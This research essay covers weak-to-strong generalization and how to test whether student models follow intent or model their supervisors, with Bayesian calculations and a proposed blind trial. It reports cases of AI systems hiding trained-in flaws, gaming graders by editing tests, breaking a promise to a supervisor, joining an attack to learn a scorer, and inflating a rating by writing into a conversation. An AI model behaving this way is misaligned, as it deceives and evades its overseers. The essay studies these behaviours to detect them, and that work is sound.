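The two students also differed in how easy they were to catch. When Marks and colleagues had the original student write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the flaws. When they had it continue a description of a strangely behaving assistant, 11.4 percent did. After the Llama student had been trained to conceal its aim, both methods almost never worked on it. A catch rate measured on one student may therefore not hold even for a close copy.

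Methods that look inside the student did find traces. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features, and examined the 20 most active. One was active where the student exploited a flaw, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that described the flaws, but in the original Llama model it mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text. The team already knew the student's secret and is unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning, picked out words linked to individual flaws, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), as well as "AI", the theme the flaws share.

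### Changing what a student believes about its supervisor

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whom a student was trying to please by changing its beliefs through training. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties want, then observed how it wrote code. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the student could not simply imitate a described behavior. Asking the student directly is a poor test if it has learned to hide the answer. Telling it in the prompt what its supervisor rewards is not much better, because a capable model may recognize the test.

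To check the method, the team built three students from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One tried to please the grader, the automated supervisor that scores answers in reinforcement learning, another tried to please users, and the third tried to please OpenAI's leadership. For each student, the team instructed the model to serve one party and kept the runs in which it did. The team then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that serving that party appeared to be its own aim, and trained a copy on the result. The team used new tasks and direct questions to confirm, independently of the test being checked, that each student favored the intended party.

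The first version of the test failed. The team used documents to teach the student what one party wanted, for example that EU law requires a certain way of writing loops, and measured how far its code shifted. The shift was about the same whichever party the documents named. The written reasoning of a student trained to please OpenAI's leadership showed why. The student read about the EU law, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and changed its code to please the leadership. If the team had started with an ordinary student, it could have drawn the wrong conclusion from such a shift.

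The revised test puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the student learns that the grader prefers some feature f and that users prefer the opposite, while another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with feature f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the student sides with the grader. The logit prevents the measure from shrinking when a feature is already very common or very rare. For example, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.4, and a rise from 89 to 99 percent as 2.5.

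On short programming tasks, the revised test identified all three students correctly. The student built to please the grader used a feature 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted it and users didn't than when users wanted it and the grader didn't. But on the three other sets of tasks, the student built to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the student rather than the test, because the original model already leaned toward the grader and this student had learned its aim least firmly. It still sided with the grader less than the original model did. A miss like this is hard to interpret with any positive control, because the test may be insensitive or the student may not have acquired the fault it was built to have.

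The team had to revise its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a catch rate measured on the students used for this tuning is likely to be too high. The researchers therefore also tested the method on two students that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the student based on gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the student based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss student sought reward more strongly than the Kimi student.

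Finally, they applied the test to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Measured in logits, the gap rose from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

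The positive controls make this result much easier to interpret, because the method had already identified the favored party in students known to favor the grader and in students known to favor someone else. A gap near zero on a new model would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues caution that it could mean either that the student does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The test also concerns conflicts that anyone could judge, such as a broken promise, so it does not measure how a student behaves on tasks its supervisor is not competent to judge.

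### Built students and natural ones

A student that came to model its supervisor during ordinary training might be harder to catch than one built to do so. A short round of fine-tuning may leave only a shallow fault, as with other installed goals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) add in *AuditBench* that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a network, which may make these models easier to examine than ones whose faults emerge across more of the network.

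Their collection of 56 models shows how much the training method affects whether a hidden behavior can be found. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, using every combination of two ways to instill the behavior and two ways to teach the model to deny it. An AI agent then examined each model and made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts when the models had learned the behavior from documents and had been taught to conceal it with examples of good denials. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent when the models had learned the behavior from sample conversations and had also been penalized directly for confessing.

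If a test with these catch rates cleared 95 percent of sound students, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the easier models and 1.2 for the harder ones. *AuditBench* could not measure how many sound students would be cleared, because all of its models had something to hide. False alarms are a concern, because one tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have.

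Nobody knows which of these constructions most resembles a natural case, so an experimenter who wants to rely on a clean result should use the lowest catch rate among the plausible constructions, not the average. The post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests building students through a process that could plausibly happen in real training, so that their internal representations are more likely to match those of a natural case. Redwood's two cheating students come closer to this than those that Højmark and colleagues built, because reinforcement learning rewarded their cheating without anyone having to write examples of it.

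Natural cases may also take forms that no one has built. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research examined why OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the website Hugging Face during a security test. They found that the most common reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked. Most built students already know what their supervisor rewards, but these agents were trying to find out. A test that only checks for known errors could miss a student that looks for new ones.

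### A blind trial

Researchers who know which students were built to model the supervisor may see signs of it that they would otherwise overlook. Marks and colleagues avoided this by giving their student to four teams that did not know its aim, and three of the teams discovered it. But one student is too few to establish a catch rate, and so are the five models in the sandbagging game. A larger trial could mix built students, sound students, and ordinary students whose rule nobody knows.

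The courier's maps would suit such a trial because a program can compute both the right route and the supervisor's. One team would build students in three ways:

- by training them on the supervisor's answers for maps of every size, as with Bob,
- by training them on documents about the supervisor's habits and then rewarding them for exploiting some of those habits,
- by reinforcement learning against the flawed supervisor, until they exploit it.

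Before handing over any student, the builders would confirm on separate maps that it has the fault. They should not use the test being evaluated for this, because discarding the students it misses would inflate its catch rate. They should also build some students that have the fault only on certain maps, such as those with more than twenty junctions, because a natural fault may appear only in some cases.

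Sound students should receive the same amount of training as the built students and read the same documents about the supervisor, but learn from correct answers on large maps. If only the built students read the documents, testers could identify them from traces of the documents. Some sound students should also make many mistakes for reasons other than modeling the supervisor, such as random wrong labels or a habit of choosing routes with few streets. Without these students, a test could score well by flagging every inaccurate student.

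The unknown students would learn in the ordinary way from the supervisor's labels. A coordinator would give every student a code and pass them all to a second team, the testers. The testers could first tune their methods on a labeled practice set, which should leave out one of the three constructions to show whether the test works on a kind of student it was not designed for. They would then commit to a rule for flagging students and submit one verdict on each. Nobody would reveal any student's identity until the testers had submitted every verdict, including those on the unknown students.

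Suppose the trial includes 120 sound students, of which the test clears 114, or 95 percent, and 40 built students of each kind:

| How the team built the students | Caught | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's answers | 38 of 40 | 19 |
| Documents and rewards | 34 of 40 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 of 40 | 2.4 |

Across all three kinds, the test catches 80 percent, which gives a ratio of 4.75. If the unknown students had been trained with reinforcement learning, though, 2.4 would be a better ratio to use for a clean result on one of them.

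The flags also give an estimate of how many unknown students model their supervisor. If p is the share that do, c the catch rate and a the false alarm rate, the test should flag a share

F = pc + (1 − p)a,

so p = (F − a) / (c − a). Suppose the test flags 14 of 40 unknown students, or 35 percent. With a catch rate of 95 percent, p is 0.30/0.90, or about 33 percent. With a catch rate of 60 percent, it is 0.30/0.55, or about 55 percent. Chance could also move the flagged share by about 15 points in either direction.

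These calculations treat the students as independent. Forty copies of one model that differ only in their random seed may all pass or all fail, so the builders should use several base models and several sets of maps. Testing one student many times shows how consistent the test is on that student, but not how well it would work on others. Human testers can take part only once with a given set of students, because afterwards they know the answers. AI agents can start afresh each time, so it is practical to compare many tests on the same students, as long as the developers of those tests have not seen the answers either.

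## Which results should change minds, and by how much

An experimenter who knows how often a test catches built students can work out what a clean result is worth. Comparing whole designs takes the same kind of calculation, starting from what each explanation predicts. The table reuses the lease, the customer list and the courier's maps:

| Design and what to look at | Intent generalization | Literal reading | Supervisor modeling | Pretraining prior |
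|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model as supervisor: performance gap recovered (PGR) | High | High, because there is usually no instruction to misread | Near zero if the student can predict the errors, otherwise high | High if the untrained student was already accurate |
| Human supervisors with expert answers: leases that non-experts misjudge | The lease the lawyer prefers | The shorter lease, if "owe" covers only sums of money | The shorter lease | The lease the untrained student preferred |
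| Instruction sets: one customer under three spellings, and a father and son with the same name | Keep one row; keep both men | Keep three rows; keep both men | Keep three rows; remove one man | Whatever common data-cleaning code would keep |
| Computable tasks: large maps | Quickest legal route | Shortest legal route | Quickest route if one-way streets are ignored | Legal route with the fewest streets |
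| Controlled errors: share of the supervisor's errors repeated, as they come to resemble the student's own | Low, rising slightly | Low, unless the literal reading leads to the same errors | High throughout | Low at first, then rising steeply |
| Prior goal: large maps after supervision on small ones | Quickest legal route | Shortest legal route | The route the supervisor would approve | Legal route with the fewest streets |
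| Tests checked on built students: answers after the student learns that its supervisor's preferences have changed | No change | No change | Answers follow the new preferences | No change |

A high PGR is compatible with all four explanations, so it is poor evidence for any of them. But on the large maps, each explanation predicts a different route. In the prior-goal design, a student might also keep choosing the route past the filling station. None of the four explanations predicts this, so that experiment needs a fifth column for the prior goal.

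### How far one result should move belief

Bayes' rule says how much a result should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an experimenter considers intent generalization and supervisor modeling equally likely. A high PGR has a probability of 0.9 under intent generalization and might have a probability of 0.7 under supervisor modeling, because a student often can't predict which items a small model gets wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so observing a high PGR raises the experimenter's belief in intent generalization from 50 to 56 percent.

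Suppose the student gives the intended answer on most of a set of diagnostic items. If that result has a probability of 0.6 under intent generalization and 0.1 under supervisor modeling, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises belief in intent generalization from 50 to 86 percent.

An unfavorable result works the same way. If the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer on most of the items, with a probability of 0.1 under intent generalization and 0.7 under supervisor modeling, the odds become 1 to 7 and belief falls to 12.5 percent. These are the possible results of both tests:

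| Result | Probability under intent generalization | Probability under supervisor modeling | Belief in intent generalization afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High PGR | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Low PGR | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Mostly intended answers on diagnostic items | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| A mixture | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Mostly the supervisor's wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |

Before running either test, the experimenter can calculate how far it should move belief on average, weighting each possible result by its probability. The average is 10 percentage points for the PGR test and 30 for the diagnostic items. It would take about seven independent high PGRs to match the evidence from one good result on the diagnostic items. The 21 positive results from EleutherAI all used the same supervisor and student models, so they count as far fewer than 21 independent results.

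High PGRs are also becoming less informative as methods improve. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of correct labels to learn which weak labels to trust. Students trained on only the trusted labels came close to the ceiling in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. If good methods produce a high PGR whichever rule the student follows, the likelihood ratio for that result approaches 1.

Comparing only two explanations can exaggerate what a result shows. Suppose the pretraining prior is a third explanation, all three start out equally likely, and the prior has a 0.4 probability of producing mostly intended answers. If the student does give mostly intended answers, belief in supervisor modeling falls from 33 to 9 percent, but belief in intent generalization rises only to 55 percent, and the prior remains at 36 percent. To separate intent generalization from the prior, the experimenter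 needs items on which the untrained student favored a wrong answer.

People who start with different beliefs can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence a result is. A likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the model following intent would move an optimist from 80 to 96 percent confidence that it does, and a pessimist from 20 to 60. If the pessimist moves less than that, the two must disagree about the likelihoods, and they can argue about those before anyone runs the experiment.

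### One experiment that combines the designs

The courier's task can combine most of the designs. A dispatcher's message describes the streets and lists several routes, and the supervisor picks the quickest legal one. A program computes the correct answer, so the experiment needs no paid experts.

Supervisors are nearly always right on small maps, which have up to ten junctions. On medium maps, which have eleven to twenty, 30 percent of their labels are wrong. Students get no labels for larger maps. As in the earlier courier task, traffic speeds are uniform in the training maps. In the test maps they vary, and each of the four explanations and the prior goal leads to a different route.

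The experimenters vary three things:

| Factor | Versions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor type | People with two minutes per map and no help from a model; a small model with the same accuracy on each size of map | Whether students learn human errors more readily |
| Error structure | Wrong labels unrelated to the untrained student's own mistakes; wrong labels concentrated on those mistakes | Whether students are keeping the answers they already favored |
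| Prior goal | Harmless (list the filling stations on the route); conflicting (pass a filling station) | Whether supervision removes a goal on maps nobody labeled |

To set the error structure, they can use a measure from *SIMIT* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text. Let M be 1 for each map that the untrained student gets wrong and 0 for the others, and let L be 1 for each wrong label. The measure is

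δ = Cov(L, M) / Var(M).

Because M is always 0 or 1, δ equals the share of labels that are wrong on maps the student gets wrong, minus the same share on maps it gets right. Suppose the untrained student gets a quarter of the medium maps wrong. If 30 percent of labels are wrong in both groups, δ is 0. If 60 percent are wrong on the maps the student gets wrong and 20 percent on the rest, δ is 0.4, although the supervisor's overall error rate is still 30 percent. *SIMIT* uses δ instead of the raw error rate because label errors that coincide with a model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes.

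The three factors give eight combinations. Training five copies of each on each of three base models makes 120 students. For each base model, the experimenters also train one copy on correct labels, as a ceiling, and another on labels with the same number of errors, placed at random. They measure how well the untrained model does with a good prompt, too.

The positive controls include sound students and students built in the three ways described for the blind trial. The Alice-and-Bob design from Mallen and colleagues is a convenient addition because a single student gives both kinds of answer. A student trained to choose the shortest distance shows whether the test can also detect the literal reading.

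### Thresholds stated in advance

Before training any of the 120 students, the experimenters publish the conditions under which they will interpret the results at all:

- The ceiling copies solve at least 90 percent of the test maps.
- The test flags at least 80 percent of each kind of built student and at most 5 percent of the sound ones.
- Before weak supervision, students pursue their prior goal on at least 95 percent of new maps.
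- On the test maps, most of a fresh group of people choose the same wrong route. Otherwise there is no clear human error for a student to copy.

They also publish the thresholds, which apply only to test maps that the ceiling copy solves:

| Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Encouraging | Students of human supervisors choose the intended route on at least 70 percent of maps and the human error on at most 10 percent, with both error structures. The conflicting goal costs at most 5 points compared with the harmless one. |
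| Discouraging | Students of human supervisors choose the human error on at least 40 percent of maps, and at least 15 points more often than the small model's students choose its error. Or the conflicting goal costs at least 20 points on large maps, even with ten times as many labels. |
| Settles nothing | A condition fails, the base models disagree, or the results fall between the thresholds. |

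These numbers are illustrative, and results from a pilot with built and sound students should replace them. With 500 test maps, chance can move one student's share by about 4 points, and comparing the five copies shows how much training runs differ. A gap of 15 points should be well above both kinds of variation.

Some results need a separate label. Students that choose the shortest route on most maps have taken the instruction literally, which is evidence against intent generalization but is not evidence for or against supervisor modeling. The remedy would also differ, since clearer instructions might fix the problem. If a student passes the encouraging threshold but the untrained model chose the intended route on almost as many maps, the student has probably kept the answers it gave before training.

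Many real results may not settle the question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the 2023 study with Burns, guessed that year in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that researchers would by default end up in "a fairly ambiguous situation". He warned that this could be fatal, because developers would have to either gamble on deploying a superhuman system or block it. Publishing thresholds stops either camp from claiming an ambiguous result as a victory, though it doesn't make the results clearer.

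### Evidence researchers have asked for

Burns and colleagues say they have no complete answer to what would convince them that developers can align superhuman models. They ask for experiments that resemble the real problem more closely, such as having third-graders supervise the strongest current models. They also want to know whether a student with a high PGR still judges well when another model trains against it. The combined experiment could test this by training a new model with each student as the reward model and checking whether the new model's routes remain legal and quick.

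"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that strong benchmark results alone would not be enough to trust a method. Researchers would also need to understand when and why it works, and be able to estimate a student model's errors without any labels. The paper suggests three properties that the intended answers should have and that researchers could measure without ground truth: the student should be able to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, its answers should be consistent with each other, and eliciting them should not require changing the model much. A student that simulates a careful supervisor well could also give consistent answers that are easy to elicit, so only the ability to disagree is direct evidence that the student isn't just predicting what its supervisor would say.

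In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed an experiment and published a forecast with it. The experiment uses a model that has learned to predict English and French text, so it must have learned something about the tone of French sentences. People train it to answer questions about grammar and definitions correctly. They pretend that they can't judge tone, but they can still reward answers about tone that sound plausible. After training, bilingual speakers check whether the model's answers about tone are true.

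Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent. He thought a model that learned to give convincing but false answers about tone would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views. If models generalized to the held-out kind of question, he thought pessimists should eventually become less worried.

Christiano also expected that models of that time would not yet have a general policy of telling people what they want to hear, though he thought this would eventually be a severe problem. Good results would therefore have left this policy as his main remaining reason for pessimism. On this view, an early success rules out ordinary failures of generalization but has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for whether later models will tell people what they want to hear. The experiment is also easier to pass now, because pretraining text contains many discussions of language.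 As a stricter test, Christiano suggested game-playing models, such as one that plays Go and answers questions about its positions.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, lowered his probability that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. He did so after two years in which larger models showed little sign of such misalignment. The change between the midpoints of those ranges corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. He did not similarly lower his probability of misalignment from long reinforcement learning on real-world tasks, because developers had done little training of that kind.

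Hubinger expects the strongest evidence about future training methods to come from careful tests on models built to have a known fault. He also wants researchers to become good at predicting how a given kind of training will generalize. A prediction is less likely to fit the results by luck than an explanation offered afterwards, so a run of correct predictions would deserve a large likelihood ratio.

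### When nobody can score the true task

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., May 2026) raises a more basic problem. It distinguishes the true task, what people want a model to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become very good at the proxy without getting better at the true task. If nobody can score the true task, nobody can directly measure how well the training generalized.

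The concern is with research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. If developers train AI models to do research by rewarding human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. In most fields, later work would expose such errors, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

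This problem also affects this section's calculations, because the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 are judgments about how students behave. Tests on built students can replace these judgments with measurements, but only for faults that somebody has thought to build.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict when it will happen, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, such as dividing it into parts that people can judge. The team recommends developing either method on tasks that resemble the true one but have known answers. These could be tasks that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching.

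Another suggestion is to use finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. A student model would see a project's plan and raw data and predict which conclusion will hold up. Non-experts would label similar projects to train it, and later studies would provide the ground truth. The student cannot have read the outcome, and the task involves the kind of judgment that developers want to hand over. More finished projects are available for weaker models with older training data, but the results from those models would then have to carry over to stronger ones.

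EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion from its replication. Because results varied so much between tasks and model sizes, it argues that even if a student generalizes well, developers need a validation set with a source of truth more reliable than unaided human supervision.

The argument does not make indirect evidence worthless. Sandwiching and computable tasks can still change the odds on how a student will behave where nobody can score it. But it limits how high belief can go, because experiments often share assumptions. Suppose a student passes four diagnostic tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the tests are independent, the combined ratio is 6⁴ = 1,296, and belief rises from 50 to 99.9 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all four share a flaw which lets a supervisor modeler pass as often as a student following intent. The probability of four passes is then

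0.6⁴ = 0.130 under intent generalization, and

0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.6⁴ = 0.013 under supervisor modeling.

The ratio is about 10, so belief reaches only 91 percent. More tests that might have the same flaw would hardly raise it, but one test that could not have that flaw would raise it further.

A 91 percent chance that a model has learned the right rule may justify more work on a training method. But in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith describes the most fundamental problem as "generalization without room for mistakes", and a 9 percent chance of the wrong rule would be far too high for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

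### The case for extrapolating

Some researchers expect methods that work on today's models to keep working as models improve. Jan Leike, another of the 2023 study's researchers, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the path to an automated alignment researcher looks continuous, so developers can adjust their methods with each model. They would need to align a model about as good as people at alignment research, whose work people could still read, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike also thinks PGR makes progress on weak-to-strong generalization measurable.

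Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

There is also reason to expect generalization to improve with capability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the conjecture that a model with strong prior knowledge of what people want will find the intended behavior simpler than the intended behavior plus a long list of human mistakes. Training would then favor the intended behavior even when some feedback is wrong. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors on language tasks. But human errors may follow a few simple rules, in which case the list would be short.

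Small steps help only if each one is reliable or if developers notice failures. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on the intended behavior, and nobody can detect a failure, the chance that all ten generations succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Leike's argument therefore depends on people being able to read and check the work. He acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman, and that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear criteria.

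The measured trends are also inconsistent. PGR rose with student size on the language benchmarks but fell in chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains with bigger students, but also with supervisors closer in size to the student. Future supervision would combine a bigger student with a wider size gap between supervisor and student, so these two trends would work against each other.

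*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) fitted curves to a related quantity, the chance that a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one in a game. When the systems were 400 Elo points apart, a gap that gives the stronger player in chess an expected score of about 91 percent, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in debates but only 9.4 to 13.5 percent in the other three games. It fell further when the overseen system was even stronger. The curve that relates general ability to skill in a game is flat, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again, so a researcher with data from only one of these parts would extrapolate badly.

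The trend in a student model's error also depends on the kind of supervisor. Suppose error falls in proportion to n^(−a), where n is the amount of data and a sets the slope of the trend. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a simple class of models, when a student can have a steeper slope than its supervisor. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student's slope can never be steeper. If the supervisor is badly tuned, a well-designed student can always achieve a steeper slope when the supervisor's errors come mostly from variance, but only sometimes when they come mostly from bias. A trend measured with small-model supervisors may therefore not apply to human supervisors, whose mistakes are often shared.

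### The case for expecting a break

Other researchers expect a change once models understand people well enough. Burns and colleagues' warning about imitation saliency supports this view. Progress measured on students supervised by small models could continue smoothly and then stop when the student can predict its human supervisors.

Another reason, from Hubinger, is that the same training might select different traits in a more capable model. A weak model may guess how a superintelligent AI would behave, but acting on that guess would earn it little reward because it lacks the ability to carry it out. A more capable model could succeed that way. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that overfitting and confusion about what supervisors want are not the main obstacles. General ability lowers the training loss in almost any environment, even one with faulty labels, but wanting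 what the supervisor intended does not. If so, we can learn little about models' aims from evidence that their abilities generalize well.

Transformer also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely as systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hide their actions.

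A prediction that trouble starts only above human level is hard to test in advance, but the version based on modeling people is easier to test. Experimenters can ask students of increasing ability which route a hurried person would choose on each map, and then which route is right. If the prediction is correct, the share of human errors in the answers to the second question should start to rise once the answers to the first become accurate. If that share keeps falling even in students that predict people almost perfectly, the argument is much weaker.

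Experimenters can run this test without waiting for more capable models. *OdysSim* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to simulate human behavior, and the model matched much larger ones on benchmarks of that skill. An experimenter could train one copy of a student this way and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then give both the same human labels on the courier's maps. If the copy that is good at simulating people repeats many more human errors than the other, the result would support the prediction of a break. The experimenter should first check directly how well that copy predicts people's choices on the maps, because a high benchmark score may partly come from fooling the judge. During reinforcement learning for *OdysSim*, one model raised its score by writing into a conversation that the relationship deserved a perfect rating.

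### What a weaker student can show about a superhuman one

A result on today's student bears on a superhuman one only to the extent that both are likely to follow the same rule. Suppose a good result on diagnostic items has raised belief in intent generalization to 86 percent for today's student. Suppose also that there is an even chance that its rule carries over, and that otherwise the stronger student is equally likely to follow either rule. Belief for the stronger student is then

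0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.68,

up from 0.5 before the experiment.

Someone who expects a break might give intent generalization only a 10 percent chance if the rule does not carry over. The result would move that person from 30 to 48 percent. Only someone who is certain that nothing carries over should keep the same belief, and that person has to explain why unfavorable results on today's students should count when favorable ones do not.

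An unfavorable result may carry over to more capable models better than a favorable one. A student that already predicts and repeats its supervisor's errors is unlikely to lose the ability to do so as it improves. Christiano was skeptical of people who would accept that current models generalize badly from a few categories but expect future models to succeed just because they are smarter. In his experiment, the model already has the relevant knowledge, so lack of ability would not explain a failure. But some larger students repeated fewer errors, so a bad result from small models alone should not settle whether larger ones will fail.

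Developers who test the same model they plan to deploy don't have to extrapolate from one model to another. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes sandwiching that model in a field where people can check the answers, chosen because it resembles the field where they can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be about as hard as alignment research but easier to evaluate. The result then has to carry over from one field to the other, which Radhakrishnan thinks is easier than carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones. The method fails if the model can tell the fields apart and deliberately behaves well where people can check. Radhakrishnan acknowledges that it is unclear how to gain much confidence about such a model.

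In some fields, experimenters can already test students that surpass people and still know the right answers. Chess programs play better than any human, and a model can produce a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read but that a computer can check. In chess, an experimenter could train the student on a weaker player's judgments and score its answers with a stronger engine. In mathematics, the experimenter could train it on a mathematician's judgments of formal statements too long to review, and score its answers against flaws inserted in advance. A good result would be strong evidence against the idea that intent generalization stops at human level. It would be weaker evidence about requests that depend on what a person values, because those lack the exact answers that chess and formal mathematics have.
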